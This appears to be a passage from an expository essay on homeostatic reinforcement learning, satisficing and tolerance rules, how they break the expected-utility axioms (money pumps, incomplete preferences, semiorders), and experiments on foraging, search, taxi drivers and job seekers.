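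The original model changes the body only when the agent acts, so an agent that reached its set point could stay there by doing nothing. Its discount factor also counts actions and takes no account of how much time passes between them. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the body change continuously, so that the agent gets hungry while it does nothing. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. If *V* is the total discounted reward, *d* the present drive and *J* the discounted total of all future drive, then

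*V* = *d* + ln(γ) × *J*.

Since γ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the highest *V* again corresponds to the lowest *J*. When γ is 0.9, *J* is multiplied by about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the discrete-time version. For the proof, Laurencon and colleagues assume that the set point is fixed, that nothing is random and that the agent can change its action at any moment.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, treat the theory as a problem in optimal control. The cost depends only on the state inside the body, but the agent mostly acts on the world outside, for example by walking to water. When the variables affect each other, the best path may lead away from a set point for a while. Their example is fever, where a higher body temperature helps fight an infection and so brings the immune system back to normal. They also require the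 drive to increase in every direction away from the set point. A tolerance band violates this requirement because the drive is flat inside it, but the equivalence between reward and deviation still holds.

Keramati and Gutkin leave open how the theory could cover rewards that correspond to no regulated variable, such as novelty. They model overeating by adding a drive-independent reward for very tasty food. Yoshida and colleagues mention an extended version that models cocaine addiction. They also mention one by Dulberg and others in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to choose the next action. Dulberg's version apparently copes better in complex environments, and it has no single drive for the whole agent to minimise.

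Keramati and Gutkin's original agent, by contrast, maximises one number. If outcomes are uncertain, it chooses the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, so it has a utility function over everything that may happen to its body. Unusually, this function depends on the agent's own state. A meal has high value when the agent is hungry, less when it is nearly full, and negative value after that, whereas an agent that simply maximised food would never stop eating.

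Combining hunger and thirst into one drive also requires an exchange rate between them. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 2 litres short of water, and the drive is the straight-line distance to its set point. Eating one unit lowers the drive by 0.78 and drinking a litre lowers it by 0.44, so the animal eats. If the modeller measures water in half-litres, the water shortage becomes 4. Drinking a litre then lowers the drive by 1.39 and eating one unit lowers it by 0.53, so the animal drinks, even though its body is in the same state as before.

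## Where tolerance rules break the axioms of expected utility

An agent that minimises its expected drive puts every outcome on one scale, so its choices satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Many other tolerance rules violate at least one axiom, and an agent that follows one of them can't be described as maximising the expected value of any utility function. Violating an axiom doesn't by itself make a rule bad, because an agent can do so for years without losing anything by it.

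### A 90 per cent rule and a coin toss

Someone in a cold cottage wants to hire a heater for the weekend. They consider only heaters that are at least 90 per cent likely to keep the room's temperature within its tolerance band, and they hire the cheapest of those.

| Heater | Chance of staying in the band | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | £10 |
| B | 89% | £2 |
| C | 100% | £6 |

If the shop has only A and B, the customer hires A, because B falls one percentage point short of the required 90 per cent. Now suppose the shop offers only two deals, each decided by a coin toss. In both deals, the customer gets heater C on tails. On heads, they get A in the first deal and B in the second, and they pay for whichever heater they get. The first deal has a ½ × 92 + ½ × 100 = 96 per cent chance of keeping the room in its band, and costs £8 on average. The second has a 94.5 per cent chance and costs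 £4 on average. Both deals meet the 90 per cent requirement, so the customer takes the second because it is cheaper.

This violates independence. The deals differ only if the coin lands heads, and in that case the customer would rather have A than B, so the axiom requires them to prefer the first deal.

A customer who traded reliability against money at a constant rate could not choose this way. A is three percentage points more reliable than B and costs £8 more, and the coin halves both differences, to 1.5 points and £4. The extra reliability is worth its price both times if the customer values a percentage point at £3, and neither time if they value it at £2. Under the 90 per cent rule, extra reliability is worth paying for only when it lifts an option over the threshold.

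A similar rule can produce Allais' paradox, which Thoma (2026) restates in today's money in *The precision fallacy*. The first choice is between €250 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of €250 million, a 10 per cent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of €250 million and a 10 per cent chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second, a combination that no utility function for money allows.

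But suppose someone accepts at most a 0.5% risk of getting nothing, and picks the option with the highest average prize when every option exceeds that risk. In the first choice, only the certain sum is within the limit, so the person takes it. In the second, both gambles exceed the limit, so the person takes the one that averages €125 million over the one that averages €27.5 million. Allais' subjects made the same two choices. Other theories also predict this pattern, so it doesn't prove that people use such a rule.

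### Risks that no benefit can outweigh

Ranked limits violate the continuity axiom. The manager of the chemical plant ranks tank pressure above product purity, so a safe plant with a pure product is best, a safe plant with an impure product is second, and an explosion is worst. Continuity requires the manager to accept some sufficiently small chance of an explosion in return for a purer product. Under a strict ranking, the manager rejects any added chance of an explosion, even one in a billion.

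The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects that such an agent would pay a fixed sum to remove any risk, however close to zero. He admits that this is only "almost" exploitation, since the agent gets a slightly lower risk for its money. In practice, a manager who took the ranking literally would have to shut the plant down, because almost everything it does carries some risk of an accident.

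The heater rule also violates continuity at its threshold. A £2 heater with exactly a 90 per cent chance of success passes, and the customer chooses it over heater C because it is cheaper. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the shop delivers a broken heater instead, the chance of success falls below 90 per cent and the customer pays £6 for C.

### Neither better nor equally good

Simon's lists of payoffs violate completeness unless someone adds weights. One dinner is better than another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The leftovers beat the sandwich by this test, but the cooked meal and the takeaway are each better on some count, so the test leaves them unranked. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a *partial order*. Simon found the same gaps in a group whose members want different things, and in a choice with several possible results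 of unknown probability.

In the LessWrong thread, pjeby claimed that human preferences generally form only a partial order, so a single score hides indecision. The argument drew on software that applies a company's rules by choosing the most specific one. Suppose one rule gives students 10 per cent off and another gives everyone 20 per cent off on Sundays. When a student orders on a Sunday, neither rule is more specific than the other. A program that ranks all its rules by number will apply one without reporting the conflict, while a program that detects the conflict can ask a manager, who may find that nobody had considered this case.

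Uncertainty about weights can also leave gaps in a person's preferences. One of the earlier scorers gave 10 points for each unit of fullness, and the other gave 5. Someone who finds both weights reasonable can rank the leftovers above the sandwich, because the leftovers score higher with either weight (59.5 to 46 and 29.5 to 21). But the cooked meal scores lower than the takeaway with the first weight (61 to 62) and higher with the second (26 to 22), so this person has no preference between them.

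Philosophers use the *small-improvement test* to distinguish having no preference from being indifferent, which are easy to confuse. Someone who is indifferent between two options, as with the identical sweets, will prefer whichever one has a penny added to it. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum essay on whether rational agents must maximise expected utility, contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't choose between these probably still can't if the egg comes with a dollar. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies the test to baskets of fruit, such as three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges.

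For the person with two sets of weights, taking 50p off the takeaway changes its scores to 62.5 and 22.5, so it still scores higher than the cooked meal on one set and lower on the other. No single utility function can express these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, the cooked meal would have the same utility as the takeaway at both £15 and £14.50, but the person prefers the cheaper takeaway. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either.

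An agent that only tests limits has complete, if rather crude, preferences. It doesn't care about improvements within the limits, so it really is indifferent among acceptable dinners. Preferences become incomplete when an agent cares about improvements in every variable but has no rate of exchange between them.

Completeness may seem to require an opinion on every possible pair of options. pjeby asked why anyone should work out which kind of pliers they would rather have their fingernails pulled out with, unless the choice was going to come up. Gustafsson answers that a person needs only a method for ranking two options when asked, just as a calculator can add two numbers without storing every possible sum. This deals with the worry about storage, but the person choosing between the cooked meal and the takeaway is comparing them now and has no method for ranking them.

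### Differences too small to taste

In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described agents that overlook small differences. He called the resulting pattern of preferences a *semiorder*. In its usual numerical form, each option *x* has a value *v*(*x*), and the agent prefers *x* to *y* exactly when

*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*) > δ,

where δ is the largest difference that it ignores. If neither option is ahead by more than δ, the agent is indifferent.

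Suppose someone prefers sweeter coffee but can't taste a difference of less than one and a half lumps of sugar. Here *v* is the number of lumps and δ is 1.5. They are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but they prefer three to one. This violates transitivity, which requires them to be indifferent between one and three as well. Their strict preferences are still transitive. If *x* has over 1.5 more lumps than *y*, and *y* has over 1.5 more than *z*, then *x* has over three more than *z*, so they prefer *x* to *z*.

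This violation comes from ignoring small differences between options. A tolerance band with sharp limits doesn't cause it, because the band tests each option separately.

Intransitive indifference can also come from a vague limit. Thoma imagines a row of flats that differ only in their fixtures, running from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, with each flat differing from the next by something like a door handle. A person wants a tasteful flat and makes no finer distinction. If one door handle can never make a tacky flat tasteful, the person is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats, yet prefers the last flat to the first. The same happens to a diner whose limit is "not too expensive" and who thinks a penny can't make the difference. A sharp £12 limit avoids this only by treating £12 as acceptable and £12.01 as too expensive.

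Simple ways of avoiding weights can produce a cycle of strict preferences. In another of Thoma's examples, a small flat has a medium commute and is close to nature, a medium-sized flat has a short commute and is far from nature, and a large flat has a long commute and is a medium distance from nature. Someone who counts advantages prefers the medium-sized flat to the small one for its size and commute, the large flat to the medium-sized one for its size and closeness to nature, and the small flat to the large one for its commute and closeness to nature.

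### The money pump

The classic argument that such preferences are harmful is the *money pump*, a series of trades in which an agent pays to get back what it started with. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. They like sweeter coffee when they can taste the difference, and otherwise want less sugar for their health. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

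The customer starts with a cup containing one lump of sugar. They pay a penny to swap it for a cup with three lumps, which tastes better. They pay another penny to swap three lumps for two, which taste the same and contain less sugar, and a third penny to swap two for one for the same reason. They have now paid three pence to get back the cup they started with, and the café can repeat the swaps.

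A drinker who knows about the offers in advance can avoid paying to end up with the original cup. They see that if they made the second swap, they would also make the third. They would rather have the three-lump cup, so they pay a penny for it in the first swap and refuse the second.

Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first. The café offers to leave the drinker in peace for a penny. If they refuse, it will offer them the two-lump cup in exchange for theirs, and if they refuse that too, the three-lump cup. The drinker reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take three lumps over one. So the second offer is a choice between two lumps and three, and they would take two. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping their one-lump cup for a penny and ending up with the two-lump cup. If having one lump fewer is worth more than a penny to them, they pay, even though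 they could have kept their cup for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The drinker who cares only about taste has no circle of strict preferences, but gets one if they also care about every penny. They prefer a free one-lump cup to a two-lump cup at 1p because the two taste alike, and they prefer the two-lump cup at 1p to a three-lump cup at 2p for the same reason. But if the extra sweetness of three lumps over one is worth more than 2p to them, they also prefer the three-lump cup at 2p to the free one. If they ignore pennies as well, this circle disappears, but a thousand ignored pennies still add up to £10. A weekly spending limit would protect them, because it applies to the total.

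Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that the exploitation is only a symptom, so people can't dismiss the problem by replying that they never meet such a café. If all three cups are on the table, the health-conscious drinker will always prefer another cup to the one they took, so no choice can satisfy them. The drinker who cares only about taste doesn't have this problem, because they can take the cup with two lumps or the one with three and not prefer any other.

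The customer with the 90 per cent rule can also spend money for no benefit. Suppose they hold the second coin-toss deal, with a 94.5 per cent chance of success at an average of £4. The shop announces that if the coin lands heads, it will offer heater A in place of B. The customer knows they would accept, because B alone fails the test, so their deal will turn into the first one, at £8. For an extra £1, the shop will sell them the same deal without the later offer. That would cost £5 on average and still pass the test, so they buy it, although they could have saved the £1 by planning to refuse A.

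Sticking to such a plan is known as *resolute choice*. Gustafsson objects that after heads the customer prefers A, all things considered, and that it is irrational to act against one's preference for the sake of an old plan. If making the plan removes the preference for A, the customer avoids the problem only by giving up the preferences that caused it. The customer might reply that the 90 per cent always referred to the whole weekend as it looked before the toss. That is consistent, but it means keeping a heater they would refuse to hire if it were the only one in the shop.

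### Never settle for less than what you turned down

When someone in the LessWrong thread asked pjeby whether they welcomed money pumps, pjeby correctly replied that a partial order isn't a circle. But an agent can also be exploited through gaps in its ranking. *There are no coherence theorems* discusses an example of this from the philosopher Ruth Chang, which can be applied to the two dinners.

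The person has the ingredients for the cooked meal. A housemate offers a £15 takeaway in exchange, on the same terms as before. The person has no preference between the two and accepts. The housemate then offers the ingredients back for 50p. The charge lowers the cooked meal's scores to 60.5 and 25.5, compared with 62 and 22 for the takeaway. The person still has no preference and accepts, so they have paid 50p to get back the ingredients they started with.

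The person could have refused either trade without acting against a preference, so this trick works only by luck. Gustafsson has a version for cautious people that does not depend on luck. The housemate announces up to four offers, and stops as soon as the person accepts one:

1. Pay 50p and keep the cooked meal.
2. Pay £1 and keep the cooked meal.
3. Swap the cooked meal for the takeaway.
4. Swap the cooked meal for the takeaway and pay 50p.

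The person might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third could lead to a more expensive takeaway and could not lead to anything they prefer to the ordinary one, so a cautious person accepts the third. The second offer is then effectively a choice between the cooked meal minus £1 and the ordinary takeaway, and they might choose either. So refusing the first offer could cost them £1 and could not lead to anything they prefer to paying 50p. They pay the 50p, even though they could have kept the meal for free by refusing all four offers.

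*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a simple defence, which is never to choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. After giving up the free cooked meal, the person will not pay to get it back. In the longer version, they will not pay £1 after refusing to pay 50p, and they will not accept the takeaway with a surcharge after refusing it without one. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the free cooked meal or the ordinary takeaway, so they have no reason to pay.

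The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Taking Z would go against a preference only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X.

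The essay concludes that many writers on AI safety were wrong to claim that theorems prove that any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will follow strategies that leave it worse off than it could have been. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Money pumps do, but they work only with further assumptions, for example that the agent does not follow the rule about options it has turned down.

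Gustafsson objects that this defence again makes the choice depend on the past. When the housemate asks for 50p, the free meal is no longer available, and Gustafsson sees no reason why having once had it should count against buying it back. The defence also requires the agent to remember what it turned down, so two people with the same takeaway and the same offer may have to respond differently because one of them used to own the ingredients.

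The rule can also miss free gains. If the housemate plans to swap the cooked meal for the takeaway and then swap it back with a pound on top, someone with no preference between the meals may refuse the first trade and miss out on the pound. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets a higher standard, *opportunism*, which requires an agent to neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains. It proposes that the agent compare whole plans before it starts. Critics of such rules worry about *trammelling*, in which past choices restrict an agent until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. A commenter on the paper objected that planning ahead only moves all the trammelling to the beginning. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore avoid losing money, but it needs memory or foresight that an agent with a single score does not.

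Some philosophers think the axioms are too strong. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. It requires only that, in a chain of options where each is at least as good as the next, the last is not better than the first. The person with two sets of dinner weights meets this weaker condition, because leaving two dinners unranked is not judging one to be at least as good as the other. The drinker who cares only about taste violates it, because one lump is as good as two and two are as good as three, but three are better than one. Theories usually relax only one of completeness and transitivity, but people violate both in the data of *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026).

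### Knowingly taking the worse option

A person can see both the leftovers and the sandwich, think the leftovers better, eat the sandwich anyway, and still have preferences that satisfy all four axioms. But they reject the principle that one should not take an option while preferring another that is available.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended such choices in 1984. In one of his examples, an office worker who has had a good lunch would enjoy a free snack from the fridge next to the desk, but doesn't take one because they are fine as they are. Simon had recommended stopping at "good enough" to people who can't easily find something better. Slote thought stopping there could be rational even when the better option is known and freely available. Philip Pettit, replying in the same symposium, argued that the worker's choice is irrational because the worker has a reason to take the better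 option and no reason to prefer the worse one.

Pettit's charge seems right if "better" means better all things considered. A worker who values moderation may prefer to go without, but then they are taking the option they rank highest, and Slote wanted to defend someone who takes a lower-ranked one. The charge does not apply to an agent that only tests limits, because it does not consider the options it leaves better. One can still ask whether anyone has good reason to be so indifferent to £3.

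Other defences of satisficing avoid this difficulty because they concern choices where no option is known to be best. If values are incomparable, as with the cooked meal and the takeaway, a person who takes either is not taking the worse one. This is a good reply to the demand that everyone find the best option, but it doesn't justify choosing the sandwich, which is worse than the leftovers on every count.

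Simon's own defence of these rules was that organisms have limited knowledge. They generally don't know how much effort further search would take, and sometimes don't even know the payoffs, since an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Anyone who faults it for missing the best option is judging it by a model it doesn't have. Simon allowed that this is right for some purposes, such as finding out which of two procedures works better.

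The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim turned the point about ignorance into a rule for choosing, called *robust satisficing*. In 2011 he, the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the physician Clifford Dacso proposed it as a standard of rational choice when the probabilities are unknown. The agent decides what result it needs, then picks the option that would still deliver that result under the largest error in the agent's estimates.

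Suppose a farmer expects one crop to bring in £120,000 if the rainfall forecast is right, and £20,000 less for every 10 per cent that rainfall is below the forecast. A second crop would bring in £100,000, and £5,000 less for every 10 per cent shortfall. If the farmer needs £80,000 to pay the bank, the first crop can lose £40,000, so it can stand a shortfall of 20 per cent. The second can lose £20,000, so it can stand a shortfall of 40 per cent, and the farmer should plant it. If the farmer needs £95,000, the first crop can stand a shortfall of 12.5 per cent and the second 10 per cent, so the first is the safer choice.

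The calculation resembles Roy's safety-first ratio, with sensitivity to error in place of the standard deviation. The farmer does not have to say how likely a drought is, but the method assumes that the forecast is a sensible starting point. If the forecast is badly wrong, being robust to small errors around it may be of little use. With several unknowns, such as rain and grain prices, someone also has to decide how large an error in one is equivalent to a given error in the other, which is again a rate of exchange. The farmer also still maximises the shortfall that the farm can survive. So robust satisficing gives the farmer a good reason to pass over the crop with the higher forecast income, but not an option that is better whatever the weather.

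### Precise scores for imprecise people

Thoma accepts, for the sake of argument, that people ought to satisfy the axioms, and thinks money pumps are the most persuasive reason for this. She criticises an inference that some economists draw from it. These economists want to measure how well off people are by people's own standards. When someone's choices are inconsistent, they look for the consistent preferences the person would have without their mistakes, and use those as the measure.

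She calls this the *precision fallacy*. The axioms may require a person to settle on precise preferences, but there can be many ways to do so, and the person's present attitudes may not favour any of them. Someone with the usual preferences in Allais' paradox could become consistent by taking more risk in the first choice or less in the second. Someone comparing a small flat near nature with flats of many sizes in a distant block would have to name exactly how large a distant flat must be for them to prefer it. No such size exists if they have never settled how much a square metre is worth in walks by the river.

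The demand for precision could mean that vague desires are irrational, so that a person who wants a tasteful flat should replace this desire with an exact standard of taste. It could also mean that the desire can stay vague, and the person only has to draw an arbitrary line when choosing and then keep to it. Thoma finds that the second reading better respects people's own aims, since it does not require them to want something else.

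In the dinner example, an adviser who gives fullness 10 points will tell the person that they really want the takeaway, and one who gives it 5 points will say they really want the leftovers. Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom. If the person finds both weights reasonable, neither adviser has measured a preference the person already had. The advisers could honestly call the sandwich a mistake, because both sets of scores rank it last, but they would have to let the person choose among the other three dinners.

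## Testing whether people and animals choose this way

If the person in the kitchen eats the leftovers, both theories can explain it. The leftovers meet every limit, and they also get the highest score if each unit of fullness is worth 5 points. A single choice is therefore very weak evidence for either theory.

A better test fixes the limits beforehand and uses a case where the theories predict different actions. Suppose the person always sees the sandwich first. If they take the first acceptable meal, they should buy it at any price up to £12, whatever else is in the fridge. If they compare scores, the most they will pay for it should depend on the other options. Few experiments separate the theories this clearly.

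### Pushing a cursor off its mark

Powers's method for finding out what an agent controls is the *test for the controlled variable*. The observer guesses a variable, disturbs it, and works out how far it would move if the agent did not resist. If the variable moves much less than that because the agent's actions oppose the disturbance, the observer keeps the guess. If it moves the full distance, the observer tries another variable.

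Marken finds the same logic in William James, who compared iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. Both seem to have a goal, but Romeo will climb over a wall to reach Juliet, while a card in front of the magnet stops the filings.

In the cursor-tracking experiments, the person can't see the computer's disturbance. The cursor's distance from its mark is the sum of the disturbance and the movement of the person's handle. With a gain of 99, a disturbance of 10 centimetres moves the cursor only a millimetre from the mark, so the handle's movements are almost equal and opposite to the disturbance.

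The test can also identify which of several variables a person is controlling. Suppose the handle moves two cursors equally, and the computer disturbs each one independently with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. To hold cursor A steady, a person must move the handle against A's disturbance, which also moves cursor B. B's standard deviation is then about 4.2 centimetres, compared with 3 if nobody touched the handle. An observer can therefore tell that the person is controlling A and not B.

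Researchers usually fit a control loop to a person's tracking, adjusting little more than its gain and delay, and compare the loop's handle movements with the person's. The correlations are typically above 0.95, which is extremely high for psychology. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because anyone who keeps the cursor on the mark has to mirror the disturbance, so any two good trackers will correlate strongly. The small errors that remain are a harder test of a particular model.

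Tracking experiments rule out a series of movements planned in advance, because the participant can't foresee the disturbance. Someone who minimised the average squared distance from the mark would move the handle in much the same way, so the experiments don't rule out maximising. Critics also object that tracking is not deliberate choice, because the experimenter tells the participant what to control, there is only one variable, and the participant doesn't have to compare options. People may control cursors this way but choose jobs by another method.

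### Three days from starvation

In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, Korn and Bach (2015) had 22 participants imagine that they were hunter-gatherers. On each trial, participants had one or two points of energy and chose between two places to forage for up to three days. Each day used up one point, and each place offered some chance of finding food. Anyone whose energy reached zero starved and won nothing from that trial. Otherwise, each point left at the end was worth 0.75 Swiss francs if the trial was one of the few drawn for payment.

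Suppose a participant with two points has to forage for three days. In the table below, the numbers for the plains come from one of Korn and Bach's illustrations, and the woods are an invented alternative.

| | Plains | Woods |
|---|---|---|
| Food on a successful day | 3 points | 2 points |
| Chance of success each day | 40% | 55% |
| Chance of starving | 36% | 20% |
| Average points at the end | 2.53 | 2.28 |

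In both places, the participant starves only by failing on both of the first two days. On the plains, the probability of this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Someone who wants the most points on average should choose the plains, and someone who mainly wants to survive should choose the woods. But the results in the woods also vary less, so someone who simply dislikes variation might choose the woods too. Korn and Bach therefore compared nine models. Some used the average, variance and skewness of the results, some distorted the probabilities, and some added the chance of starving.

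The models that included the chance of starving did best overall, and the simplest of them was enough:

score = average points + ξ × chance of starving,

where ξ is negative for someone who avoids starvation. These models gave the best fit for only 11 of the 22 participants, however, so the other half were better described by something else.

The winning formula is itself an expected utility, although Korn and Bach present the result as favouring survival along the whole path over the utility of the endpoint. If ending with *x* points has utility *x* when *x* is above zero, and ending with zero has utility ξ, averaging these utilities gives exactly the same score as the formula. If ξ is −2, the plains score 2.53 − 0.72 = 1.81 and the woods score 2.28 − 0.41 = 1.87, so the person chooses the woods. Korn and Bach acknowledge that such a function would describe the choices, though they don't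 think it would be simpler or explain more. In their game, anyone who runs out of points on the way also finishes with none, so the effect of the path can't be separated from that of the endpoint. A game that separated them would have to let players run out, suffer for it, and still finish with points.

Another finding is harder to explain with a utility function over money. The participants had already faced the same gambles as casino wheels, with no mention of food. They avoided zero there too, but less strongly than when zero meant starvation, although zero cost them the same amount of money in both versions. The foraging version always came second, so practice may also have contributed to the difference.

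*Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* (Korn and Bach, 2018) describes a later experiment in which participants earned money only if they survived five days in a virtual forest. Each day, they could wait and lose one point of energy, or forage and either gain up to four points or lose two. The chance of foraging successfully depended on the weather, which changed at random. Working backwards from the last day gives the policy with the best chance of survival, as it does for the bird that needs 10 units by dusk.

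The participants mostly used a simpler rule and foraged when that day's chance of success was high. The rule leaves out how much energy they have left, and this omission matters most when they are down to one point. Waiting then means certain starvation, so even a 10 per cent chance of food is worth taking. Still, someone who used only this rule would have starved in 15 per cent of the forests, a lower share than with any other simple rule Korn and Bach considered.

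Among the 28 participants who did the task in a brain scanner, the best policy explained part of what the simple rule did not. The evidence for this was less clear among 21 others outside the scanner. In both groups, a policy that looked ahead over all five days fitted the choices better than policies that looked ahead over fewer days. The simple rule and the best policy led to different choices on about a fifth of trials, and on those trials people who followed the simple rule answered about 90 milliseconds faster.

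So people can look ahead to protect a limit, but they do it imperfectly. Because the payments made survival the only thing worth pursuing, the experiment shows how people keep to a limit when paid to, but not whether they would set one for themselves.

Low reserves can also lead people to take more risks. In an online hunting game in *Dying to cooperate*, hunting a hare always brought 100 calories, while hunting a stag brought 200 half the time and nothing otherwise. The less energy players had left, the more often they chose the stag, and the effect was stronger in harsher environments. A fixed dislike of variation can't explain this, because both hunts had the same average return. The pattern resembles the energy-budget rule for birds, though the evidence for that rule in animals is weak. But hunting the stag also meant cooperating with someone else, so the choice was not only about risk.

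### Watching people search

Satisficing is particularly hard to detect from final choices. If someone buys the fourth-best of ten cameras, an observer can always suppose they looked at that one first and found it good enough, but they may instead have preferred it to the others. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that when search is incomplete, a person may choose one option over a better one only because they didn't know about the better one. The paper proposes recording the provisional choices people make as they think.

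Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, did this with sums of money. Each option was a prize written as a string of additions and subtractions, such as "four plus eight minus three", so participants had to work out what it was worth. They could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer picked a moment they couldn't predict and paid them the prize they had selected at that moment, so it was in their interest to always have selected the best prize they had found so far.

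People who search one option at a time should switch only to larger prizes. If they also satisfice, they should keep searching until their current prize exceeds some level. Most participants followed both patterns. They often missed the largest prize, and their stopping levels explained many of these misses.

Caplin and colleagues then estimated the stopping levels for lists of different lengths and difficulty.

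| Number of prizes | Level with 3 operations per prize | Level with 7 operations per prize |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 6.36 |
| 20 | 11.18 | 9.95 |
| 40 | 15.54 | 10.84 |

Participants settled for less when each prize took longer to work out, as a maximiser would, like the house seller when waiting costs more. But they held out for more when the list was longer. The standard theory of optimal search doesn't predict this, because in that theory the best level to hold out for doesn't depend on how many offers remain. Together, these results suggest that participants used a rule of thumb rather than the optimal calculation.

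Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, describes a related test for when researchers can see which options people look at. A satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at everything. An online shopper who views six pairs of shoes and goes back to buy the second breaks this rule.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose from sets of different sizes under time pressure. Participants were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, which is also how Simon's house seller treats offers that arrive on the same day. So people who have seen both the leftovers and the sandwich probably don't treat them as equal. Participants' rule for when to stop looking combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

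### Staying with a good deck

People seem less willing to compare options when they have to remember what each is worth. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026), 258 people chose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Each ace paid two cents, and the share of aces in each deck drifted up and down without warning.

Most models of learning assume that people estimate the value of both decks and compare them. In models of foraging, an animal judges only the patch it is using and leaves when the value drops below a threshold. The two kinds of model make different predictions when both decks are good. If each deck pays 80 per cent of the time, someone who compares them can't tell which is better and should switch often, while someone with a threshold of 50 per cent has no reason to leave their current deck.

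Participants switched less when the decks were generally good, as the threshold account predicts. Zid and colleagues also examined whether the value of the other deck affected the decision to stay. Only three participants showed both signs of comparison, staying more when their own deck was good and less when the other deck was. The contrast is somewhat weaker than this number suggests, because in more than half the participants even the value of their own deck had no statistically detectable effect. The overall pattern of switching matched neither account perfectly but was much closer to the threshold account.

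A threshold model fitted people's choices better than the usual learning models in all five of the experiments that Zid and colleagues analysed. In simulations, agents that compared the decks chose the better one more often than agents with a threshold, so better results don't explain why the participants used a threshold. Comparing should also have been easy with only two decks. The model fits are strong evidence for something like an aspiration level in repeated choices with uncertain payoffs, but they concern a single limit on a single variable.

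### Taxi drivers and their daily targets

A driver who rents a taxi by the shift can decide each day when to stop. Economists expect drivers to work longer on busy days, when they earn more per hour. A driver who aims for a fixed daily income will do the opposite. With a target of $150, they work ten hours on a day when they earn $15 an hour and seven and a half hours on a day when they earn $20. If they worked ten hours on the busy day and seven and a half on the slow one, they would earn $312.50 over the two days instead of $300, for the same total hours.

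Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, looked for this in three samples of drivers. They estimated the *wage elasticity* of hours, the percentage change in hours worked when the hourly wage rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity of −1 means that a driver who earns 10 per cent more an hour works about 10 per cent less and takes home about the same amount. The estimates were significantly negative in two of the three samples. For inexperienced drivers they averaged about −1, as a daily target implies. In their 1996 working paper, the economists suggested that drivers set themselves a loose target and stop when they reach it.

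The economist Henry Farber replied in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* with new data on when drivers end their shifts. Two drivers might both have worked seven hours, one earning $150 and the other $100. If drivers have a target of $150, the first should stop and the second should keep working. If they instead stop because they are tired, income should make little difference. Farber found that the hours worked so far had a large effect on the decision to stop, while income had little or none.

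Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, analysed a sample of all the taxi trips recorded in New York from 2009 to 2013, which numbered about 900 million according to Decision Science News. Drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the higher earnings. He also found that hourly earnings were no higher in the rain. This rules out a popular explanation for the shortage of taxis in the rain, which is that drivers reach their targets early and go home. He thought they stopped because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

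This rules out the simple version of the target theory, at least as a description of most drivers, but a more flexible version might still hold. A driver who expects a busy Friday may set a higher target for Friday, in which case only unexpected changes in wages should produce target-like behaviour. Farber estimated that only about an eighth of the variation in wages was unexpected. In 2011 the economists Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng proposed that drivers have targets for both hours and income, based on what they expect that day, and showed that this could reconcile Farber's earlier findings with the negative elasticities. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported in 2021 that money earned late in a shift affects the decision to stop more than money earned early in it. A fixed daily income target can't explain this, because every dollar counts equally towards it. The finding fits a target that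 rises as the driver gets used to the earlier income.

These versions are closer to Simon's adjustable aspiration level than to a thermostat. They are also harder to refute, because researchers must infer the targets from the same kind of data the targets are meant to explain.

### Job seekers who want the best

Psychologists have also asked whether some people maximise and others satisfice. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire to measure this, the Maximization Scale. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "I never settle for second best".

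In a 2006 study, Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz used items from the scale and followed 548 students at 11 American universities as they looked for their first jobs. Students with high scores had starting salaries about 20 per cent higher than the others, roughly $44,500 against $37,100. But they were less satisfied with their jobs, felt worse throughout the search and thought more about options they had not pursued.

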